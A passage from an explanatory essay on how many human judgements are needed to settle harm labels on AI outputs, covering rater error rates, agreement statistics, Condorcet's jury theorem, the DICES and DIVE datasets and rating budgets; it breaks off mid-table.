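# How many human judgements settle a safety label on an AI output, and when to stop asking

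## Why several people judge the same AI output

To find out whether an AI system is safe, developers and outside researchers ask people to mark its outputs as harmful or safe. An *output* may be a chatbot's reply or an action by an AI agent, a system that operates a computer or other tools on its user's behalf. The people who mark outputs are *raters*, and they follow a written policy that defines what counts as harmful. A *judgement* is one rater's answer about one output. Raters misread, tire and disagree, so many projects collect several judgements on the same output and combine them, most simply by majority vote, into one recorded answer, the *label*. The share of outputs labelled harmful is the failure rate, which affects whether the developer releases the system. Each extra judgement takes time and money, so somebody has to decide how many to collect and when to stop.

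### From one reply to a release decision

*GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test cases about risks to older people, includes the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. The question is harmless for most adults, but an older person with limited mobility could fall badly while doing the job. Under the policy that Fan and colleagues wrote for such cases, the reply must openly acknowledge the age-related danger, here climbing alone in poor light, and must avoid enabling the risky act, for instance by suggesting that the user wait for help. A reply that fails either requirement counts as unsafe.

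Suppose the chatbot gives a list of steps that opens with a reminder to take care on the ladder. The first rater answers "safe" because of the reminder. The second answers "harmful", objecting that the reminder would suit a thirty-year-old just as well and that the chatbot gives the instructions anyway. The third agrees with the second. By two votes to one, the reply is labelled "harmful", which is the label the written policy calls for. If the project had stopped after one rater, it would have recorded the reply as safe.

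Repeating this over many prompts gives a failure rate. Fan and colleagues put 500 risky prompts to each of ten models and found unsafe replies in 10.2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Two AI models judged the replies first, and three researchers decided the cases where they disagreed. A developer considering a release would compare this kind of rate with a limit set beforehand, then release the system, fix it or hold it back.

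Whether an individual label is right, such as the one on the ceiling-light reply, is a separate question from whether the system's rate of harmful outputs is acceptable. A project can get the rate right with wrong labels because opposite errors cancel. If it overlooks three harmful outputs and wrongly flags three harmless ones, six labels are wrong but the total is correct. A project can also label a hundred outputs perfectly and still learn little about a harm that occurs once in a thousand, because nine times out of ten a sample of that size contains no case of it. Anyone who blocks individual replies or trains a model on the labels needs each label to be right, while the decision to release the system depends on the rate.

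### Two kinds of error

A rater can make two kinds of error. A *missed harm* is a harmful output labelled "safe", and a *false alarm* is a harmless output labelled "harmful". Three quantities determine how many of each to expect. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful outputs that the rater labels harmful. *Specificity* is the share of harmless outputs that the rater labels safe. *Prevalence* is the share of sampled outputs that are actually harmful, which depends on the system and the prompts, not the rater.

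Let a system produce 10,000 outputs of which 10 are harmful, a prevalence of 0.1%. One rater with sensitivity 0.7 and specificity 0.99 reads them all. On average:

| | Rater answers "harmful" | Rater answers "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmless outputs | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 107 | 9,893 | 10,000 |

The rater is right about 99% of the time, but only 0.1% of the outputs are harmful, so a person who answered "safe" to everything without reading would be right 99.9% of the time. The rater misses nearly a third of the harmful outputs, and only about one in fifteen of the outputs they flag is really harmful. Even with the misses, the false alarms raise the measured failure rate to 1.07%, more than ten times the true rate.

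If three such raters judged every output and made mistakes independently, a majority vote would cut the false alarms from 100 to about 3. It would cut the missed harms only from 3 to a little over 2, because each rater has a 30% chance of missing any given harmful output, and the vote fails when at least two of the three miss it. The assumption that raters make mistakes independently is often doubtful.

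Published error rates need checking before they go into such a table. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a "true positive rate" of 79.5% for an automated evaluator that flagged harmful runs of computer-using agents. That phrase usually means sensitivity, but here it is the share of flagged runs that human raters confirmed (132 of 166), so it doesn't show how many harmful runs the evaluator missed.

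### What an agreement figure measures

Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires knowing the right answer. For most outputs nobody knows it, so studies report how much raters agree with one another or with an existing label.

The plain percentage of agreement has an obvious weakness. When nearly everything is safe, two people who answer "safe" almost every time will agree almost every time, whether or not they have read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It starts from the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall share of "harmful" answers but scattered them at random:

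kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more raters, and Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works when some judgements are missing.

*Pander Score* (2026), a study of flattery in chatbots, compares an automated judge's yes-or-no flag with the median human rating on 77 items and finds 92% agreement. The judge flagged one item and the raters flagged five others, so they agreed only on items that neither flagged. Correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of about −0.02.

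Kappa varies with prevalence even when the raters stay the same. If two raters of the same quality who err independently label the 10,000 outputs above, they agree on 98.0% of them. Chance alone would produce 97.9% agreement, so kappa is below 0.05. If the same two raters label a sample in which half the outputs are harmful, their raw agreement falls to 78%, but kappa rises to 0.52.

The same effect appears in real data. Three raters in *CourtGuard* (2026) applied the safety policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium, to replies that different attack methods had drawn from AI models. On one set of 100 replies they were unanimous 92% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.527. On another they were unanimous only 80% of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.725. If all three saw every reply, these figures imply that the less common answer made up about 6% of judgements in the first set and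 about 41% in the second. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of answers, and a kappa from a sample rich in harmful outputs should not be applied to ordinary use, where harm may occur in one case in a thousand.

### How many raters recent studies used

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita and Welty, 2026) gives three to five judgements per item as the usual number. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), one careful grader can be enough for an objective feature, such as whether an agent's tool call succeeded, but harmfulness needs several.

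In practice, the number of judges varies more than that. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, checked their automated labels against one person's judgements. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, used two experts. Jones and colleagues used three raters, as did *CourtGuard* and *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in models that reason at length before they answer. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected ten judgements on each item in *BabelSafe*, a safety test in 13 languages, and Fan and colleagues collected twenty.

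| Study | Items judged | Judgements per item | Agreement | Who is compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Tanwisuth | 105 replies | 1 | 68.6%; kappa 0.564 | Rater and automated label |
| Said and Sani | 270 replies | 2 | kappa 0.692 | The two experts |
| *Chain of Risk* | 80 samples | 3 | 84.3%; kappa 0.683 (final replies) | Pairs of raters |
| *CourtGuard* | 850 replies | 3 | 87.7% unanimous; Fleiss' kappa 0.786 | The three raters |
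| Jones and colleagues | 166 agent runs | 3 | 70.5% unanimous; Fleiss' kappa 0.453 | The three raters |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,040 prompts and replies | 10 | 81.6% on average | Raters and labels from AI models |
| Fan and colleagues | 100 replies | 20 | kappa 0.81 | Majority of raters and benchmark label |

The rows in this table are too different to rank. Some compare people with people, and others compare people with a label that machines helped to produce. The tasks also differ. The rater in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study chose among six types of response, which leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between "harmful" and "safe".

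Still, the table gives a fair amount of evidence that one judgement is an unreliable basis for a label. In Jones and colleagues' study, the raters split two to one on 49 of the 166 runs, so the result would have flipped if one person in the majority had changed their mind. They disagreed mostly about harm. All three raters agreed 94.6% of the time on whether the agent had done what the evaluator described, but 81.2% of the time on whether that behaviour was truly harmful.

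Safety labels also depend on who does the judging. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares AI models as annotators on BeaverTails, a large public set of safety labels, and finds that any two of them conflict on 10 to 20% of samples. It estimates that a new group of human raters could change between 3,000 and 6,000 of the labels. The paper extrapolates this estimate from AI models to people, based on earlier findings that people disagree more on such tasks than AI models do.

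### Why agreement is not correctness

Agreement statistics cannot detect a mistake that every rater makes. If the three raters of the ceiling-light reply had all been young and had all forgotten about falls, they would have agreed perfectly on the wrong answer. Gupta and Tanwisuth acknowledge this limit. With AI assistance, they reviewed the 33 replies on which their rater and their automated judge had disagreed, and found that both had applied the instructions inconsistently. The rater had put four replies in a category meant for answers that treat outside text as information rather than as commands, but none of the four did so, and one was a joke. They did not audit the other 72 replies, which counted as successes and would contain any errors that the rater and judge shared.

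Careful raters can still disagree, because it may be unclear what the correct label is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts scored replies to users with mental-health problems. Their reliability was poor on every factor, with a single-rater intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical scores) below 0.40. They disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes, and the disagreement was systematic because they worked from different clinical frameworks. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, removed four scenarios because the user's request was too ambiguous for annotators to reach a defensible label.

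A single agreement figure also doesn't show which label people dispute more. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, collected 600 judgements from safety experts on machine-written prompts in 11 languages. The experts endorsed 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. They often rejected a "benign" label because the prompt still seemed harmful after the pipeline had softened it. The study covered prompts rather than outputs, but the same problem applies to outputs. To assess the risk of missed harm, a project needs to measure how often people reject the label "safe", which an average over both labels doesn't show.

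### What another judgement costs

If a rater earned $12 an hour and needed a minute per judgement, about the time it takes to read 250 words, one judgement on each of 10,000 outputs would take 167 hours and cost $2,000 in wages. Three judgements on each would cost $6,000, and twenty would cost $40,000. A minute is plausible for a short reply but far too little for an agent run. Jones and colleagues' raters had the whole record of actions, reasoning and screenshots to inspect against four criteria. Some paid judgements are also unusable. One analysis in *Pander Score* kept 673 of 1,883 judgements after attention checks and other filters, which nearly triples the cost of each usable judgement.

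Delay is harder to measure in money. Neuwinger and colleagues describe recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work as costly and slow, which is a serious handicap when developers release new models every few months. *CASTLE* (2026), a test of whether chatbots adapt safely to individual students, used ten annotators per reply on a validation sample and left the rest to automated evaluators because human evaluation of every reply would take too much money and time. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, had eighteen bilingual annotators judge 3,000 outputs. It limited the work by sending only a subset to a second annotator, and a senior reviewer made the final decisions.

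Rating can also harm the raters. Zhao and colleagues warn readers that their paper's contents may disturb or offend, and raters have to read such material as part of their work. The 60 participants in Fan and colleagues' survey rated self-harm and suicide as the most serious of the risks they were asked about, at 6.64 on a scale that ends at 7. If a chatbot's reply encourages a lonely user to end his life, a project that asks twenty people to judge it instead of three exposes seventeen more people to that reply.

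## What it means for a label to be settled

Whether a label needs three raters or twenty depends on what it is for. A label is *settled* when, by a stated criterion, it needs no further judgements. Projects can choose from at least four criteria, which can lead to opposite labels for the same output.

### Four criteria and four hard cases

A label rests on a *stable majority* if adding more raters from the same pool would not change which answer is ahead. It agrees with the *expert answer* if a qualified person would give the same label. It agrees with the *policy answer* if it applies the written policy correctly, even if people disagree with the policy. The remaining criterion, a *known spread of opinion*, applies to the raters' answers as a whole. It is met if the project can state, within a margin it fixed beforehand, what share of a stated population would call the output harmful.

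Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerously high dose of a painkiller in the tone of a patient leaflet, and nine of ten lay raters approve. If nine-tenths of the whole rater pool would approve, a majority of five raters would answer "safe" 99% of the time, so the majority label would be stable. But a pharmacist would call the reply harmful, and it breaks any policy that forbids dangerous medical advice. The level of approval in the pool is also still uncertain, since nine approvals from ten raters are compatible with anything from 55% to almost 100%.

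A joke that splits raters almost evenly gives the reverse pattern. If 51% of the pool found it harmless, a project would need about 6,800 raters for a 95% chance that most of them call it harmless. A hundred raters are enough to place the share between roughly 40% and 60%, which may be all the precision anyone needs. It is hard to say who would count as an expert on the joke, but the policy may still determine the label, for instance if it bans jokes about a listed group.

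Some outputs fall into a gap in the policy. For example, a user makes a hateful remark and the chatbot changes the subject, but the policy requires a "safe response" without defining the term. Raters may clearly lean one way, but the policy doesn't determine which label is correct. An expert who gives a verdict here is in effect proposing what the policy should be.

A very stable majority can still contradict an expert, as when nineteen novices call a medical reply safe and one pharmacist calls it harmful. But the pharmacist may be wrong about the policy, because knowing medicine is different from knowing what the policy permits.

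| Case | Stable majority | Expert answer | Policy answer | Spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose that nine of ten approve | "Safe" | "Harmful" | "Harmful", if the policy bans dangerous advice | Vague after 10 judgements |
| Joke with an even split | None | No obvious expert | Depends on the wording | Within about 10 points after 100 judgements |
| Output in a policy gap | Possible | A proposal for the policy | None | Measurable |
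| One expert against nineteen novices | "Safe" | "Harmful", if other experts agree | Depends on who read the policy correctly | Known for novices only |

The choice of criterion also affects how best to spend a rating budget. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, simulated different ways of spending one. For checking whether a model matches the majority vote, adding items generally helped more than adding raters per item. For capturing the range of opinion, only adding raters per item helped, often to more than ten.

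Experts may not agree on the right answer. The three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* disagreed despite a common scoring guide and a 90-minute session to align their standards. One item asked how well a reply made clear the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 because she or he wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A colleague was content if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. This colleague gave 170 replies a 4, and the stricter psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging the two scores gives those 163 replies a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's view.

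Experts agree more on some tasks. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who rated chatbots' handling of suicide risk reached a reliability of about 0.77, where 1 is perfect. A more concrete scoring guide may explain the difference, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. A project that relies on an expert's answers should therefore have a second expert judge a sample of the same outputs to check whether they agree.

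### Condorcet's argument for more raters

The classic reason for adding raters is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It applies when the question has a right answer, raters err independently, and each rater has the same probability *p*, above one half, of finding that answer. The probability that the majority is right then grows with the number of raters and approaches 1.

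With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If independent raters are each right with probability *p* = 0.7, the majority of a panel of three is right 78% of the time. Five raters reach 84%, eleven reach 92% and twenty-one reach 97%. Accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows because, by the law of large numbers, the share of raters who are right settles close to *p*, which is more than half.

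For safety labels, the second premise must be stricter. Raters must be right more often than wrong on harmful outputs and on harmless outputs separately. If one output in a thousand is harmful, a rater with a specificity of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.4 is right about 99% of the time. But a majority of three such raters would catch only 35% of the harmful outputs, and a majority of eleven only 25%.

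Philosophers have attacked all three premises. Some deny that a moral question, such as whether a joke is harmful, has a right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) replies that the theorem needs only a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the vote. Even a standard that a society has constructed will do, if it existed before the vote. A written policy can meet this condition. (Some crowdsourcing research takes another route and defines the correct answer as the one raters are most likely to give, which makes a stable majority correct by definition.)

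The argument is weaker where the policy is vague, because raters may then be answering different questions. It also doesn't guarantee that raters can find the answer. Whether an output endangers a user may depend on how isolated that user is, and raters who see only the text cannot know that, however many of them are asked.

The objection to the second premise is that raters who are right about most outputs can still usually be wrong about a particular one. For the output with the wrong dose, each lay rater has a 10% chance of being right. A majority vote is right 2.8% of the time with three raters and 0.9% with five, so adding raters makes the wrong label more likely.

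Independence fails because raters read the same words, share a language and an education, and often sit through the same training. Keeping their answers secret doesn't remove these common causes. One reply is to hold the common causes fixed. Among judgements on a single output, differences in wording can't make errors rise and fall together, so the remaining errors are closer to independent. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the more circumstances one holds fixed, the more likely it is that some of them are misleading, and then the second premise fails.

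Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) accept this and prove a weaker theorem, that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. The theorem assumes that outputs on which raters do well are at least as common as outputs on which they do equally badly. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on nine outputs in ten, and 20% of the time on the tenth. A single rater is then right 74% of the time overall. From that average, Condorcet's original theorem would predict 96% accuracy for eleven raters and nearly 100% for a very large panel. Eleven raters are actually right 89% of the time, and no panel can do better than 90%, because a large panel nearly always gets the tenth output wrong.

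I think safety projects should have this version in mind. It supports adding raters as a general practice, since average accuracy rises. But it doesn't guarantee that any single label is correct, and nothing about an individual output shows that it is one of the misleading ones.

The theorem also assumes that raters are equally able, which matters for the lone pharmacist. If an expert who is right 95% of the time shares a majority vote with two novices who are right 60% of the time, the panel is right only 82% of the time. Weighting votes by ability avoids this loss. But if raters err independently, and "harmful" and "safe" were equally likely beforehand, eight unanimous novices would outweigh the expert. Each novice's odds of being right are 1.5 to 1, so their combined odds are about 26 to 1, while the expert's are 19 to 1. This calculation treats the novices as eight separate sources of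 evidence. If none of them knows the safe dose, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion, and the pharmacist should prevail. How often real raters make the same mistakes has to be measured.

### What DICES and DIVE found

Condorcet's theorem assumes that a minority answer is a mistake, which the majority corrects. Two large datasets can test that idea because they contain far more judgements per output than most projects can collect.

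*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) analyses 350 conversations from its dataset, each at most five turns long, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers across combinations of age group and ethnicity, and every rater judged the last reply in every conversation. Raters answered sixteen questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, and a single "yes" made a rater's overall judgement "unsafe". The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving the same answer throughout, which left 104 judgements per conversation. Just over 60% of these judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

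A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a group of five experts verified the label. These experts write the guidelines for raters, so their label comes close to a policy answer. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations, or about 119. On 30% the expert answered "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and on 4% the reverse. Each conversation already had 104 judgements, so more raters would overturn only the close majorities. A stable majority therefore does not reliably predict the experts' label on this material.

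*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a similar collection for AI-generated images. It has 1,000 pairs of a prompt and an image, and 637 raters from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. Each rater judged about 50 pairs on a five-point scale, once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others. Raters from 20 to 30 of the groups judged each pair. Reliability was low, at 0.24, partly because the researchers chose to favour pairs on which earlier raters were split.

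Those earlier raters had training in safety policy. They missed many of the images that the diverse raters flagged for bias, and fewer of those flagged as violent or sexually explicit. In DICES, by contrast, the experts flagged more than the crowd did. A project therefore can't assume that policy-trained people are always stricter and correct the crowd's labels on that basis. Rastogi and colleagues didn't record the policy-trained raters' backgrounds, so they can't tell whether training or life experience caused the difference.

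DIVE found real but modest differences between groups. A Black rater scored personal harm higher than a White rater with probability 0.57, and a woman scored it higher than a man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. In simulations, five-person panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 bias images that panels drawn from everyone else passed. That is about 6% of the 450 bias images, enough to matter for a release decision, but most of the disagreement in DIVE lies within groups.

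### Error or information

Such disagreement can mean that some raters are misapplying the policy. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* offers good evidence for this from DICES. Its method fits a simple set of rules to each rater's past judgements and compares those rules with rules fitted to the expert labels. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe when the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had answered well. They had been instructed to judge the chatbot's reply, so these judgements are mistakes and shouldn't be counted as a minority view.

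The same analysis also found disagreements of another kind. Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. Experts labelled both kinds of reply "safe", but the policy didn't clearly cover either. Other disagreements were between groups of raters. When a chatbot responded to the claim that the Earth is flat with kind words and a change of subject, millennial raters tended to find the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

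People who treat disagreement as information start from cases like these. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgements on AI harm, warns that averaging away disagreement may leave AI systems reflecting a narrow set of values. Wang, Díaz and colleagues, in *Just a Strange Pic*, read the 5,372 comments that DIVE's raters left and found reasons that the study's categories of bias, violence and explicit content didn't cover. Raters mentioned fear more often than any other emotion, including for images they had not marked as harmful. One rater found red paint frightening because most people would take it for blood. Only about 17% of judgements came with a comment, and a third of the raters left none, so the comments are better evidence that such reasons exist than of how common they are.

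A count of judgements looks the same whether the dissenter is right or wrong. One dissenter among ten may be a pharmacist who has noticed the wrong dose, or a careless rater who judged the user's question instead of the AI's output. The dissenter may also belong to the group that a little-known slur targets. If only one person in ten recognises the slur, there is a 73% chance that nobody on a random panel of three will recognise it, and a larger panel will usually outvote those who do.

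I think the dispute is mostly about what the label is for. A developer who wants to know whether outputs comply with a policy must treat a judgement on the wrong text as an error. Someone who wants to know whom the policy fails to protect needs the dissenting judgements and the reasons for them. A project can serve both purposes by recording one label under the policy and keeping every judgement with a short reason. Aroyo and colleagues admit that they cannot fully separate sincere belief from rater error in DICES, and other projects will have the same problem unless they record reasons.

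### Why "not settled" has to be a possible verdict

A *stopping rule* is a procedure for deciding, from the judgements so far, whether to ask for another. If the rule can end only in "harmful" or "safe", it will produce one of them even for the evenly split joke. Three raters will all agree on such a joke a quarter of the time. If the project instead keeps asking until one answer has a *lead* of three, meaning three more judgements than the other, it will stop after nine judgements on average. The record will then show a clear lead that arose by chance and was equally likely to favour either label.

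A third verdict, "not settled", keeps such outputs visible. It differs from a rater's "unsure", which describes one person's state of mind. A label can remain unsettled even when a hundred raters are each confident. An unsure rater may only need a clearer picture. DIVE asked unsure raters whether the image was unclear or they lacked the cultural context, and their answers help a project decide what to do next.

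Projects often lose this information when they simplify their data. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel difficult prompts on a four-point scale with "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" in the middle. They then merged the four points into two labels for training and testing, so a user who sees only those two labels cannot tell which prompts people were unsure about. On prompts that several people had labelled, kappa for the merged labels was 0.55, and the new labels matched the original dataset on only 72% of prompts.

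Disagreement between raters is not enough to identify the labels that are not settled. Three lay raters will unanimously approve the wrong dose 73% of the time, so a project that sends only split outputs to a pharmacist would usually miss the error. Outputs that take special knowledge to judge should count as not settled until someone with that knowledge has judged them, even if all the lay raters agree.

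The next step for an unsettled label depends on why it is unsettled. Expert review suits disputes over facts, as in the cases of the wrong dose and the lone pharmacist. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 protocol in which raters justify their scores in writing and arbitrators review the disagreements before fixing the final label. Review helps less with the joke, or with the psychiatrists' dispute over AI disclaimers, because a second expert may disagree with the first.

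When the policy has a gap, changing the policy is the better remedy, because one new sentence can settle the labels of all similar outputs. A new rule can also let lay raters apply expert knowledge. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), researchers worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write criteria for replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Non-specialist raters then reached substantial agreement. Earlier labels have to be checked against any new rule, since outputs already marked "safe" may break it. A developer who has seen which outputs failed can also rewrite the policy so that they pass, so the project should record each change and the reason for it.

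The project can also count unsettled outputs as harmful. This needs no further judgements and guards against missed harm, but it causes false alarms. If the label decides whether a user sees a reply, some users will miss harmless replies. If the label feeds into a failure rate, the effect can be large. For example, if 20 of 1,000 outputs are labelled harmful, 950 are labelled safe and 30 are unsettled, the failure rate is 2.0% with the 30 counted as safe, 2.1% with them left out and 5.0% with them counted as harmful. Under a release limit of 3%, the system fails only if they are counted as harmful.

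Suppose an expert then spends ten minutes on each of the 30 unsettled outputs, five hours in total, and finds six harmful. The rate becomes 2.6%, and the system passes. Counting unsettled outputs as harmful gives a developer a good reason to pay for this work, whereas a developer allowed to count them as safe gains by leaving them unsettled.

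## How many judgements to collect when the number is fixed in advance

The simplest stopping rule is to collect the same number of judgements on every output and fix that number before rating starts. A team can then book raters and work out the cost in advance. The right number depends on how accurate a majority vote among that many raters is, and on what else the same money could buy.

### The accuracy of a majority vote

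Suppose an odd number *n* of raters judge an output independently, and each gives the correct answer with probability *p*. The probability that exactly *k* of them are right is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* raters out of *n*. The majority is right whenever *k* is more than half of *n*, so its accuracy is the sum of these terms from k = (n + 1)/2 up to n. For five raters who are each right 80% of the time, the terms for five, four and three correct answers add up to 0.3277 + 0.4096 + 0.2048 = 0.9421.

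| Raters | Majority right, if each rater is right 80% of the time | Majority right, if each rater is right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 57.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 59.3% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 62.1% |

The last column describes a hard output, such as a reply whose harm depends on a detail that many raters skim over. Raters are still right more often than not, so Condorcet's theorem applies, and the majority becomes more likely to be right as the panel grows. But it would take about 160 raters for the majority to be right 90% of the time.

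Adding raters improves accuracy slowly because two more can change a label only if the panel was split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. Take three raters who are each right 80% of the time. The wrong answer leads two to one in 9.6% of cases, and two newcomers correct it 64% of the time, which adds 6.1 percentage points to accuracy. The right answer leads two to one in 38.4% of cases, and the newcomers overturn it 4% of the time, which subtracts 1.5 points and leaves a net gain of 4.6. On the hard output, the newcomers add 10.1 points and lose 8.3, so the net gain is only 1.8.

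In the other 52% of cases on the easier output, the first three raters agree, so the fourth and fifth judgements the project pays for cannot change the label. If the project collects only four judgements and breaks ties with a coin toss, the label is exactly as accurate as it would be with three.

Most collections mix easy and hard outputs. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on 900 easy outputs and 55% of the time on 100 hard ones. With three judgements per output, the majority label is wrong on about 136 outputs, 43 of them hard. With nine, it is wrong on about 55, 38 of them hard. The 6,000 extra judgements correct about 76 labels on the easy outputs and only 5 on the hard ones.

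Raters also differ in ability. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out the case of three raters whose accuracies are *p* − *d*, *p* and *p* + *d*. Their formula simplifies to

P(majority right) = 3p² − 2p³ + d²(2p − 1)

When three raters have accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, their majority is right 90.2% of the time, hardly better than the best rater alone. With accuracies of 65%, 80% and 95%, the majority is right 91% of the time, so a project that knows who its best rater is would do better to ask only that rater.

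### Where the habit of three to five came from

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) traces the custom of collecting three to five judgements per item to *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008), which examined whether cheap online workers could replace experts in labelling language data for machine learning. Snow and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to give ten judgements per item on five tasks, including judging how similar two words are and whether one sentence follows from another.

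The number four comes from one of the five tasks. Workers scored 100 news headlines for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and for how positive or negative the headline was overall. Six experts had already scored the same headlines. Snow and colleagues averaged the scores of every possible group of one to ten workers and measured how closely each average tracked the experts' scores. On average, four workers did as well as one expert.

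The number of workers needed varied widely around that average. Two were enough to match one expert on anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise took nine. Even ten workers fell short of one expert on fear. Matching one expert was also a modest target, because a single expert's scores had an average correlation of only about 0.6 with those of the other experts.

The other tasks vary just as much. Ten workers reached 99.4% accuracy in telling apart three meanings of the word "president", and in their one disagreement with the official answer, the official answer was wrong. Ten workers reached 89.7% accuracy in judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task where experts had agreed with one another on 91% to 96% of items. None of the tasks involved a rare class of items that would be dangerous to miss.

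Snow and colleagues also found an alternative to hiring more workers. They used items with known answers to estimate how often each worker gave each answer when it was right and when it was wrong, then weighted the votes accordingly. This weighting raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points on the sentence task and 3.4 points on a task about the order of events. For raters who are right 80% of the time, going from three to five judgements per output brings a similar gain but costs two-thirds more.

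### Another judgement or another output

A project with money left over can buy another judgement on an output it has already labelled or a first judgement on a new one. Sheng and colleagues studied this choice for training data, the labelled examples a model learns from. They took 12 datasets with known answers, added errors to the labels at a controlled rate, trained a classifier on the result and tested it on correctly labelled examples.

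Repeated labelling helped when labels were noisy, though not always. It could be the better choice even when labels were not especially cheap. The case for it was stronger when obtaining a new item had its own cost, because relabelling an old item avoids that cost. Relabelling selected items generally worked better than relabelling all of them.

Collecting more judgements per output shrinks the sample less when outputs are expensive to produce. Suppose a judgement costs 20 cents and the budget is $600. If outputs are free, the project can label 3,000 outputs with one judgement each or 1,000 with three, a reduction of two-thirds. If each output is an agent run that costs $2 to produce, the project can label 272 runs with one judgement each or 230 with three, a reduction of only about 15%.

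Researchers have disputed the result for training data. According to Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Lin, Mausam and Weld argued in 2014 that labelling new items once each is usually worth more than labelling the same items repeatedly. In any case, a model can learn a sound general pattern from examples with scattered errors, whereas in an evaluation the project calculates its result directly from the labels.

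Researchers write an evaluation budget as N × K, where N is the number of outputs and K is the number of judgements on each. A thousand judgements could cover 1,000 outputs once, 100 outputs ten times or 10 outputs a hundred times. Suppose half of a system's outputs would each strike 80% of raters as harmful, and the other half 20%. Researchers may want the average share of "harmful" answers over all outputs, which is 50% here, or the share for each output, which is either 80% or 20%.

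| Outputs × judgements | Standard error of the overall average | Average error in one output's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.6 points | 32 points |
| 100 × 10 | 3.3 points | 10 points |
| 10 × 100 | 9.6 points | 3 points |

The two columns move in opposite directions. The overall average is most precise with one judgement per output, because each new output adds both a new case and a new rater's opinion. The share for a single output becomes precise only when many people judge that output. Most of the disagreement in the research on N and K arises because studies need different quantities.

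### Simulated comparisons of two models

Pandita and colleagues built a simulator to find the best split. It simulates models that answer the same question as the raters, such as whether a comment is toxic. Each simulated item has its own probabilities for the possible answers, drawn from a distribution fitted to real data. The raters and model A each draw K answers from those probabilities. Model B draws from the same probabilities mixed with random noise, so A is better by construction.

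Finally, the simulator tests whether the data show that A is better. It repeats the comparison 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times with the answers of A and B shuffled together, so that neither model is better. The *p-value* is the share of shuffled comparisons that favour A more strongly than the real ones do. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a significant difference.

The researchers tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 judgements and values of K from 1 to 500. Their five datasets cover toxic comments, the chatbot conversations in DICES, offensive material judged by people in 21 countries (D3code), and two questions about job-related tweets. They scored the models on several measures, including *accuracy*, which compares the model's most common answer with the raters' most common answer, and *total variation*, which compares the full spread of answers. If raters split 60 to 40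 and the model splits 80 to 20, it is off by 0.2 on each answer, or 0.4 in total.

For a moderately large difference between the models, the following table shows the smallest budget that reached significance and the K that gave the lowest p-value at that budget.

| Data | Budget for accuracy | Best K | Budget for total variation | Best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
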